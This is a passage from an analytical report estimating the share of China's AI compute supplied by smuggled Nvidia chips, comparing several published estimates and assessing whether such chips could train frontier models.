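| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
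| **Total** | **2.84 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

Leaving out the chips abroad gives the share inside China:

452,000 ÷ (460,000 + 904,000 + 452,000) ≈ 25%

H20s make up nearly half of the legal imports. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with 70,500. The range for the total was calculated by adding up the low ends and the high ends of the individual ranges, so it is probably too wide.

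Remote use is the largest item and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it with a simulation of data centres that Chinese companies have built or rented in Southeast Asia, mainly a ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. It added a multiplier for unreported arrangements. ChinaTalk also asked the four biggest US cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's estimate would add 56%, but King's figure is hypothetical, so the similarity does little to confirm either.

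One reason to leave out this rented compute is that Washington can cut off China's access to it, which it can't do with smuggled chips. The 25% figure is therefore more useful for estimating what China would keep if the cloud route closed. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. That is a weaker reason to leave it out, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building.

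The share also depends on how we measure the chips. The rows below use ChinaTalk's figures, except for the number of smuggled chips (378,000), which combines ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 with CNAS's for 2024.

| Smuggled chips as a share of | |
|---|---|
| All compute China can use | 16% |
| Compute in mainland China | 25% |
| Foreign companies' chips in mainland China, by compute | 50% |
| All AI chips in mainland China, by number | 8% |
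| Compute in mainland China, if an H20 equals an H100 | 15% |

Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of China's AI chips by number (one in twelve) than by compute, because they are much more powerful than the average chip there. The last row is only a rough guide to inference, since it adjusts just the H20.

The high end of ChinaTalk's range for smuggling is seven times the low end, but the smuggled share of AI compute inside China rises only about fourfold, from 12% to 50%. The share rises more slowly because extra smuggled chips also add to the total.

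### How Epoch AI gets to a third

Epoch AI says that the nearly 300,000 H100e in its list of alleged cases would equal about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself. From this we can work out its denominator:

300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 million H100e

660,000 ÷ (1.2 million + 660,000) ≈ 35%

Epoch AI's 90% interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, implies that between 19% and 57% of China's AI compute was smuggled.

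Epoch AI's "quarter" is the ratio of alleged smuggled compute to the rest of China's AI compute, so the alleged cases make up 20% of the total. Its "third" is estimated smuggling as a share of the total.

The 1.2 million probably leaves something out. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold worldwide, not counting smuggled ones. With about 20 million H100e in the world, that is a little over 1 million. But this count covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's figures for the same three companies add up to 1.16 million, and it finds another 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chip designers. Including them lowers Epoch AI's share slightly:

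660,000 ÷ (1.36 million + 660,000) ≈ 33%

So "roughly a third" survives the correction. ChinaTalk's 25% is lower mainly because its estimate of smuggling is lower.

Epoch AI's current ownership data already include smuggled chips, so adding 660,000 when repeating the calculation would count them twice.

According to Epoch AI, the 660,000 is about 3% of the world total. xAI, a leading US developer, had roughly the same amount at the time. If Nvidia lost track of a few per cent of its output, those chips could make up a third of the compute in China.

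### CNAS's share of one year's purchases

CNAS (2025) estimated a much lower share. Smuggled chips could account for between 1% and 30% of the inference compute China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 6%. The median for training compute was 10%.

CNAS's figure is the smuggled share of the compute China added in 2024, while ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate the share of all the compute China had accumulated. By their estimates, smugglers brought in two to three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so a figure for 2024 leaves out most of the trade. CNAS also rated chips separately for training and inference. The smuggled share is lower for inference because China bought so many H20s that year.

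Even for 2024, CNAS seems to have used a much larger denominator. Epoch AI converts CNAS's median to 103,000 H100e. If that was 10% of the training compute China acquired, about 930,000 H100e must have come from other sources in a single year. Other data don't show nearly that much. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which would be about 170,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's rating for the 910B. Adding every H20 that China bought up to April 2025, and every chip that the smaller Chinese designers have ever sold, gives

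170,000 + 224,000 + 204,000 ≈ 600,000 H100e.

That generous total would put the smuggled share for 2024 at about 15%. CNAS's estimate is 10%, so it must have included compute that ChinaTalk leaves out, or rated the chips differently. Most of the gap between CNAS's 10% and Epoch AI's third comes from the difference in method, so it doesn't show that the smuggled share tripled.

### Working back from what China runs

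ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the work Chinese AI systems do rather than on chip sales. Corvino and Aqib Zakaria, who counted the chips, didn't compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino's total was 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as Zakaria's.

For inference, Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and so on keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest single item is business use, at 50,000, which he set at 40% of his estimate for the United States. Casual users hardly matter, since 300 million people sending a few short queries a day need only about 1,000 H100e. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time:

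237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised this by half in case the company had understated it, and scaled up to all of China's developers. The result was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip:

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

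Together these make about 558,000 H100e, the least that China could get by with. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a data centre:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

With 10% in use the total would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle overnight and training clusters that wait eight months for their next run. The compute actually running, averaged over the year, is 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training. If 20% of the fleet is running, the total should be

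271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e,

half of Corvino's answer. To get 2.8 million, one has to believe that China uses less than a tenth of its compute at any given moment. This is possible, since China has bought chips very quickly and built some data centres that stand half empty, but the close match with Zakaria's total looks partly lucky.

Even a better demand estimate wouldn't help much in measuring smuggling. In principle, we could subtract the other sources from it and count the remainder as smuggled. ChinaTalk's other three sources add up to 2.39 million, so Corvino's total, which assumes 20% of the fleet is in use, leaves about 400,000. But the remainder would be under 40,000 if 23% were in use and about 890,000 if 17% were, and nobody knows the utilisation rate to within three percentage points.

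### The Chinese government's total

China's National Data Administration says the country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

Converting this to H100e depends on the numerical precision used, because halving the length of the numbers about doubles the operations a chip can do per second. An H100 does roughly 1.98 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and 0.99 with 16-bit ones.

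| If the official figure is for | H100e |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 800,000 |
| 16-bit numbers | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit numbers | At least 3.2 million |

The 8-bit reading would give China much less compute than ChinaTalk finds from legal imports and domestic chips alone, and the 32-bit reading would give it far more than anyone else estimates for the mainland. The 16-bit reading is the most plausible because it falls between ChinaTalk's 1.36 million without smuggled chips and its 1.82 million with them. But if the precision is chosen to fit the other estimates, the figure can't also be used to confirm them.

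It is also unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips. Chinese law gives owners no reason to hide them from government statisticians, but owners may not want a record that US investigators could find. If the total measures 16-bit performance and includes every smuggled chip, subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates for other sources of compute leaves about 240,000 H100e of smuggled compute, or 15% of the total. If the total excludes all smuggled chips, China's legal and domestic compute is larger than ChinaTalk estimates.

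The official series is too erratic to settle a question about a few hundred thousand H100e. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry counted 2.185 million petaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. That implies about 790,000 in June 2025, so the total would have doubled in the following six months. At 16-bit precision, that six-month increase is about 800,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues' production figures for Huawei total only about 550,000 for all of 2025, and Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling that year is 480,000. Data centres may have switched on chips bought earlier, or the two agencies may count differently.

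### Huawei's front-company chips

ChinaTalk's domestic total includes Huawei chips made with the dies that front companies ordered from TSMC, of which there were more than 2.9 million according to Patel and colleagues. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count required

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies.

TSMC's dies probably didn't supply all of these chips, though there were enough to do so. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was also making Ascend dies, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last up to nine more months. But they say Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without that stock.

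These aren't smuggled chips, but someone who wants to know how much of China's compute depends on broken US rules would still have to include them, and they make a very large difference:

| Huawei compute made with TSMC dies | Smuggled or front-company share of compute in China |
|---|---|
| None counted | 25% |
| Half | 44% |
| All | 63% |

The front companies may matter more than the smugglers for that broader question. They also require a different remedy, because customs officers in Malaysia cannot stop an order placed with a factory in Taiwan.

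Huawei's AI chips are domestic in the sense that a Chinese company designed and sold them, but their memory also came from abroad, often legally. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory to keep their processors supplied with data. The US announced controls on this memory in December 2024, and in the month before they took effect, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of it. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

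### Dead chips and slow ones

ChinaTalk's total includes chips that have since failed, but this has little effect on the smuggled share. The oldest chips are the A100s that China bought before October 2022, and they provide only 62,000 H100e. If all of them had failed, the smuggled share would rise from 25% to 26%. Smuggled chips may fail more often than others because Nvidia won't service them. If a tenth of them have failed and all the legal and domestic chips still work, the share falls to 23%.

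The performance of Chinese chips is a bigger issue. ChinaTalk uses the manufacturers' ratings and says it is unclear how closely the chips match them. DeepSeek found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, while its rating implies 77%. If all Chinese chips fall short by the same proportion, they provide about 706,000 H100e rather than 904,000, and the smuggled share rises to 28%. If they deliver only half of their rated speed, the share is a third.

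Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling with Epoch AI's also gives a share of about a third. Only that last adjustment changes the share as much. A reasonable estimate of the smuggled share of the mainland's AI compute is a quarter to a third, though the true figure could be as low as an eighth or as high as a little over a half.

### The position at the end of 2026

A projection for 2026 needs three additions to the stock inside China, and the evidence for each is patchy.

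Licensed H200s have added little. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Nvidia's licensed sales in its third quarter could have covered about 94,000, but the two known buyers had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland. IDC's sales data show 678,000 other Nvidia accelerators going to China in the first half of the year. US exports of the H200 were still minimal in July, so these must have been mostly weaker models. If they were about as fast as an H20, they added 100,000 H100e. The year's legal imports therefore come to between 140,000 and 290,000 H100e, depending on how many H200s crossed the border and whether the weaker chips kept selling.

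Chinese production is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei to about 300,000 chips in 2026, fewer than the year before. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Both forecasts now look low, because IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first six months of 2026. Those would equal 190,000 H100e if all were 910Bs and 440,000 if all were 910Cs, but the mix is uncertain, and some may have come from existing stock. If the second half of the year matches the first, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designers would together add between 500,000 and 1 million H100e over the year.

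The best new evidence on smuggling again comes from trade records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Servers recorded as coming from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far more than that of an ordinary one. The paper accepts that some of the mismatch between countries' records is innocent. If all $11 billion was spent on smuggled servers, it would buy about 310,000 H100e in H100s or 530,000 in B200s. Smuggling in 2026 may therefore have been roughly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025.

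The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025, with Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling, and adds the midpoint of each range. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.14–0.29 | 0.68 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 0.90 | 0.5–1.0 | 1.65 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.3–0.5 | 1.06 |
| **In mainland China** | **2.02** | | **3.4** |
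| Used remotely | 1.03 | Little change | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **3.05** | | **4.4** |

Based on these numbers, smuggled chips provide 31% of the compute in mainland China and 24% of all the compute Chinese companies can use. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the starting estimate, the mainland share ranges from 18% to 51%.

The remote figure comes from the Institute for Progress. Its October 2026 study, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million used remotely. That is close to the 4.4 million here. The two totals aren't independent, though, because they share the remote figure, and Tim Fist, who works at the institute, helped produce the CNAS estimate that both later models of smuggling draw on.

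It also fits Grunewald's statement that smuggled and remotely used chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. In the table, smuggled chips provide 24% and remotely used chips 23%, a total of 47%. ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 give a total of 52%, so the combined share may have fallen slightly during 2026, as Huawei increased its output and remote use hardly grew.

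TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. This is compatible with the table if the H200 is the only legal foreign competitor at the high end. When smuggled chips are included, Chinese suppliers provided only about three-fifths of the high-end compute that arrived in 2026.

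The Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with remote use nearly tripling to 2.8 million. It made that forecast before the United States issued its rule on remote access in November. Nanos and colleagues also cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would hurt both smugglers and cloud companies. If remote use stays at 1 million and nothing else in the forecast changes, the 2027 total falls to 7 million and the smuggled share rises by a quarter.

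## Whether smuggled chips can train frontier models

China probably has more than enough smuggled chips to train a frontier model, meaning one that rivals the best of its time. Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock, 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, is at least twenty times what Anthropic would have needed to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The harder problem for a single developer is collecting enough of the chips, connecting them and keeping them running. Several Chinese developers seem to have trained models on banned chips, but they may have rented them abroad.

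### How many chips a training run takes

To finish a training run in a given time, a developer needs

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs

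5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 163,000 H100s,

which is a quarter of the smuggled stock.

Most frontier models now seem to need far less than that. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

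The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that training the larger Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that Anthropic's next big model, due to start training in January 2027, will take 1.5 × 10²⁷. The table applies the formula to each figure.

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Share of smuggled stock |
|---|---|---|---|
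| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 33,000 | Under 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 98,000 | 15% |
| The example above | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 25% |
| Anthropic's next big model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 488,000 | 74% |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many chips, and so does one that trains with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. A developer that achieves 20% utilisation needs twice as many.

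The largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a cluster of 33,000 would draw about 43 megawatts, less than a twentieth of that. So a Chinese developer would need a far smaller data centre than Colossus 2 to train a model of the size McCandlish described.

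The leading Chinese models seem to have needed even fewer chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates training compute from the number of parameters that a model uses for each token and the number of tokens in its training data. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, it arrives at 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips running for two to three months. At 2.5 H100e each, that is

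2,000 × 2.5 = 5,000 H100e

3,000 × 2.5 = 7,500 H100e,

or about 1% of the smuggled stock. The top of the range of uncertainty, 8,000 chips, would be 3%. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048, so the estimates are probably not far off.

Moonshot says K3 rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on some tasks, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleges that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. If Kratsios is right, K3 needed so little compute partly because Anthropic had already used much more, and a small cluster might be enough only to follow other labs' frontier models.

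#### The rest of a developer's compute

Frontier developers use chips for more than the final training run. According to 凤凰网, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, because algorithms are improving quickly. But he says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

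Suppose the final run takes a tenth of a developer's research compute for the year. A cluster that completes the run in 90 days could do about four such runs in a year, so the developer needs about two and a half times as many chips:

32,500 × 10 ÷ (365 ÷ 90) ≈ 80,000 H100s

That is 12% of the smuggled stock, not counting the chips that serve users. The one-tenth is an assumption, but the general point matters for the export controls, because a Chinese developer with one smuggled cluster might be able to train a model that someone already knows how to train and still lack the compute for the experiments that lead to the next one.

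### Turning servers into a cluster

A frontier training cluster is a set of chips networked to work as one machine and large enough to train a frontier model. In 2025 Nvidia called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition", technically and economically, because it won't support those products. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters and how easily engineers outside Nvidia could fix its hardware.

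Whether Nvidia is right depends on what its support provides that a Chinese operator can't get elsewhere.

#### Servers, racks and links

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly. An H100 can exchange data with the other seven in its server at up to 900 gigabytes per second, but its link to other servers typically carries about 50. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 Blackwell chips at speeds like those within a server, so an operator can spread one copy of a very large model over more chips without slowing them down.

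Racks are harder to smuggle than servers, but developers trained frontier models on eight-chip servers for years before the racks existed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, despite their slower links, by writing software that kept the chips busy while data moved. An operator without racks gets less out of each chip, but that doesn't rule out training a frontier model.

The cluster also needs switches, cables and network cards. Nvidia sells a popular system called InfiniBand, but fast Ethernet also works, and several companies, including Huawei, make it. Meta used Ethernet to train the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Designing such a network without Nvidia's engineers takes time and skilled people, but large Chinese cloud companies have both.

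#### Mixed generations

Smugglers sell what they can get, so a buyer may end up with A100s, H100s and B200s. In the usual method of training, chips wait for one another after each step. If an operator divides the work equally between 1,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s, the H100s spend about two-thirds of their time waiting:

2,000 × 0.32 = 640 H100e

The H100s would do better alone, at 1,000. The operator can give the A100s a smaller share of the work, or use them for something else, such as running models for users. So a mixture of chips makes the largest possible cluster smaller, but the other chips can still be used.

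#### Power, cooling and software

The cluster for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would draw 43 megawatts and need a large data centre, but China has plenty of electricity and some half-empty data centres. Cooling the chips doesn't require Nvidia's help. Ordinary eight-chip servers can use air cooling. Blackwell racks need liquid cooling, which Chinese companies can build, though a badly installed system can damage expensive hardware.

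Nvidia's drivers and programming tools are free to download, and Chinese engineers have used them for years on chips they bought legally. An operator of smuggled servers loses paid support and may have to fix rare faults itself. Software could stop smuggled chips from running in future if chips had to verify their location first, but the tracking proposals so far are mostly meant to detect smuggling rather than disable chips.

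#### Repair

Repair is where Nvidia's argument is strongest, because chips in a training run fail often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and roughly half came from faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of these faults took out one chip, the failure rate was

210 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.3% in 54 days,

or nearly 9% a year. A cluster of 32,500 H100s would then lose about 2,800 a year, or 235 a month.

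An authorised customer can return faulty chips to the supplier. The owner of smuggled ones has to repair them or buy more. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen Chinese firms specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips. One of them said that it fixed up to 500 a month, for about $1,400 to $2,800 each. If its claim is true, that one firm could handle the whole cluster, for at most

2,800 × $2,800 ≈ $8 million a year,

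which is about 1% of what the chips would cost at Epoch AI's central price. Some faults are beyond repair, and Blackwells may be harder to fix than the H100s and A100s that made up most of these firms' work. But even if no chip could be repaired, the owner would only have to replace 9% of them each year. That is expensive, particularly at grey-market prices, but still affordable for a company that could buy the cluster in the first place.

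The repair business is also evidence that many smuggled chips are in use. H100s were never legal to sell in China before the H200 licences, so a firm that mainly repairs H100s must have customers with smuggled chips. But the repair business doesn't show how large those customers' clusters are.

#### Whether it is a losing proposition

The best evidence on price comes from an alleged deal in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of financing documents. They show a Beijing company, Lingmeixin, renting 32 servers with B300 chips to Moonshot for $64.8 million, about 350% more than the going rate in the United States. Lingmeixin borrowed about $30 million to buy the servers.

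On those terms the owner does very well, since the rent is more than twice the loan. The customer pays four and a half times the US rate. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, so at an illustrative US rate of $2 an hour it would cost

70 million × $2 = $140 million

in the United States, and about $630 million at the Qingyang mark-up. Alibaba or ByteDance could pay that. A start-up might have to settle for a much smaller run.

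Nvidia is therefore partly right about the economics, at least for customers who rent, but its technical argument looks weak. Lack of support makes a smuggled cluster slower, more expensive and less reliable. But none of the requirements above seems to make training impossible at the scale of K3, and probably none does at 33,000 H100s, although nobody has publicly documented a smuggled cluster that large.

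### Getting enough chips into one place

Dozens of small sellers could supply an enormous number of chips in total and still leave no developer with enough for a frontier run. The number of orders needed for 32,500 H100s shows how much this matters:

| Source of the chips | Orders or shipments needed |
|---|---|
| Orders of 250 chips, as one vendor described in 2024 | 130 |
| Orders of 4,800 chips, the largest that the press described in 2024 | 7 |
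| The alleged Supermicro shipments of April and May 2025 (29,000 H100e) | About 1 |

A buyer who places 130 orders has to deal with many brokers, check for fakes and accept whatever configurations they have. The orders would also take so long that the first servers would be ageing before the last arrived. A buyer operating at the scale of the Supermicro case could have got nearly all the compute it needed in a few weeks.

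Seizures in Malaysia suggest that the smaller trade continues. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes 72 server units declared as "computer components", and Fortune reports another seizure, worth $12.2 million, in October. At about $414,000 for a server with eight B200s, the October shipment would have contained about 30 servers. Officials did not name the final destination of either shipment. Seizures are also a biased sample, because a smuggler who splits a large order into small parcels loses only one parcel when customs officers find it.

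A large shipment doesn't necessarily go to one user. The brokers in the Supermicro case could have divided the servers among many customers. The broker "William" arranged 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical appliance company, according to a newspaper passage that Epoch AI quotes. The company might have wanted that many chips for its own products, or it might have been buying them for someone else.

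Rental companies collect chips from several sellers and rent them to one developer. The alleged Qingyang chain looks like a small example. In that chain, Lingmeixin, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. When chips pass through companies like these, investigators can't infer the size of a cluster from the size of the orders that filled it.

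One developer would need about 1% of the national stock for a training run the size of K3's, up to 5% for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and perhaps 12% if it also wanted to do the surrounding research. One or two developers quite plausibly have 1%. To reach 12%, a single buyer would need the equivalent of more than half of everything Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case.

#### Training across several sites

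A developer that can't put enough chips in one building could spread a training run over several. Google has reported training a Gemini model across data centres, but it had fast private connections between them. The owner of scattered clusters of smuggled chips would have to rely on much slower links.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If two sites each keep a copy and exchange a 16-bit update for every parameter, each update comes to 5.6 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, sending it takes

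5.6 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ ≈ 450 seconds.

If a training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle 96% of the time. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cuts that to about 4%. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that such infrequent exchange could work with little loss of quality, on models of up to 400 million parameters. K3 is 7,000 times larger than the largest of those. Later projects have applied the idea to bigger models, but trying it on a frontier model would still put an expensive training run at considerable risk.

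Each site also has to hold a whole copy of the model. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so K3 would need 45 terabytes, the memory of at least 560 H100s. Scattered lots of a few dozen chips are therefore too small to serve as sites, but ten sites of 3,250 H100s could in principle replace one site of 32,500.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is generating answers, which separate groups of chips can do independently, sending back only the text and the scores. Scattered chips therefore become more useful as developers do more reinforcement learning. Training over several sites reduces the need to gather chips in one place, but the developer still needs the same number of them, or slightly more.

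### Who seems to be using banned chips

#### DeepSeek

A US official alleged in early 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Nvidia had earlier dismissed as far-fetched a report that "phantom" data centres were supplying DeepSeek.

Unemployment Labs later found technical evidence for part of the allegation. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers. On a GPU, the pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of it survive in the finished model. Will DePue, who wrote the analysis, searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and hardware layout for ones that reproduced the traces. The traces in DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched a B200 or B300, and those in V4-Pro matched a GB200 or GB300, the versions Nvidia puts in its large racks. DeepSeek released both models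 in April 2026.

The method looks reliable. It correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, and the matches were far too strong to be chance. But it identifies the chip used to create the model's starting values, and a developer could in theory have trained the model on different chips. It also doesn't show where the chips were. The traces would look the same whether DeepSeek trained on smuggled B200s in Inner Mongolia or rented ones in Malaysia.

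The evidence on DeepSeek's older models has a similar gap. The company says it trained V3 on H800s. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told Congress in 2025 that admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to activity that was illegal under US law, so DeepSeek had a reason to hide them if it used them. DePue's method can't show whether it did, because H800s, H100s and H200s leave the same traces.

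#### Moonshot

Kimi K3 also matches the GB200 or GB300. Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were. If Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, it didn't use chips smuggled into China for that run, though the arrangement may still have broken US rules.

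The Qingyang documents concern chips inside China, but those chips can't have trained K3. Moonshot supposedly signed the deal in August, a month after K3's release, and the servers contain B300s, which leave a different trace from GB300s. At eight chips per server, the 32 servers hold 256 chips, about a tenth of what K3 needed. A training run the size of K3's would take them roughly two years.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and took no part in the financing. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about them, Stan reports. Someone may have corrected a false entry or removed an embarrassing one. Nvidia and Supermicro say they do not deal with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence, though the US government has not announced any for this type of chip.

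Moonshot's other plans suggest that it didn't have all the chips it wanted at home. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relays a report that Moonshot's next model will be much larger and that the company was looking for more Blackwells. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that in November Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in Indonesia, after the United States announced its rule on remote access. A developer with a large, cheap supply of smuggled chips would have had little reason to make that deal. But the Indonesian chips may have been cheaper, so this is only weak evidence that Moonshot couldn't find smuggled ones.

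#### Other developers

DePue also found traces of Blackwells in recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the legal H800 as well as the banned H100.

This fits the theory that the largest Chinese companies avoid the grey market for fear of US sanctions, but another explanation is that they have had other ways to get chips. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance to use, more than ten times his best estimate for K3's run. A company like that has less need for smuggled chips, at least while the new US rule lets it keep the ones it rents.

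#### Data centres in the desert

Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, Quartz reports. If all of them were H100s, they would make up about 17% of Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled stock. The average data centre would have

115,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 3,200 chips,

which is less than K3's run needed if they are H100s and about enough if they are Blackwells. An average can also hide one very large site.

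These plans are good evidence that some companies expected to get banned chips in large numbers, but they don't show that the chips arrived. Developers have reasons to apply for more land or electricity than they can use, and they may have hoped that the US government would relax the rules.

#### Universities and buyers in Russia

Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that universities on US trade blacklists bought Nvidia chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* lists Tsinghua University among several institutions with close defence ties that have obtained restricted chips. The known quantities are small. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in such purchases, enough to fill seven servers.

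Some chips may not stay in China. WireScreen identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Their advertisements don't prove that they sold any, but any such chips that passed through the mainland would count as smuggled and wouldn't give Chinese developers lasting compute.

### What smaller holdings can do

Most of the documented buyers have far too few chips to train a frontier model. They can still do a lot with them.

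Smuggled chips can run a model that someone else has trained. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so a company with a few servers can download one and use it. K3, which is unusually large, takes up 2.8 terabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so each copy needs two servers. The 32 servers in Qingyang could hold 16 copies, each serving many users at once. Running models would be a much more sensible use for these servers than training.

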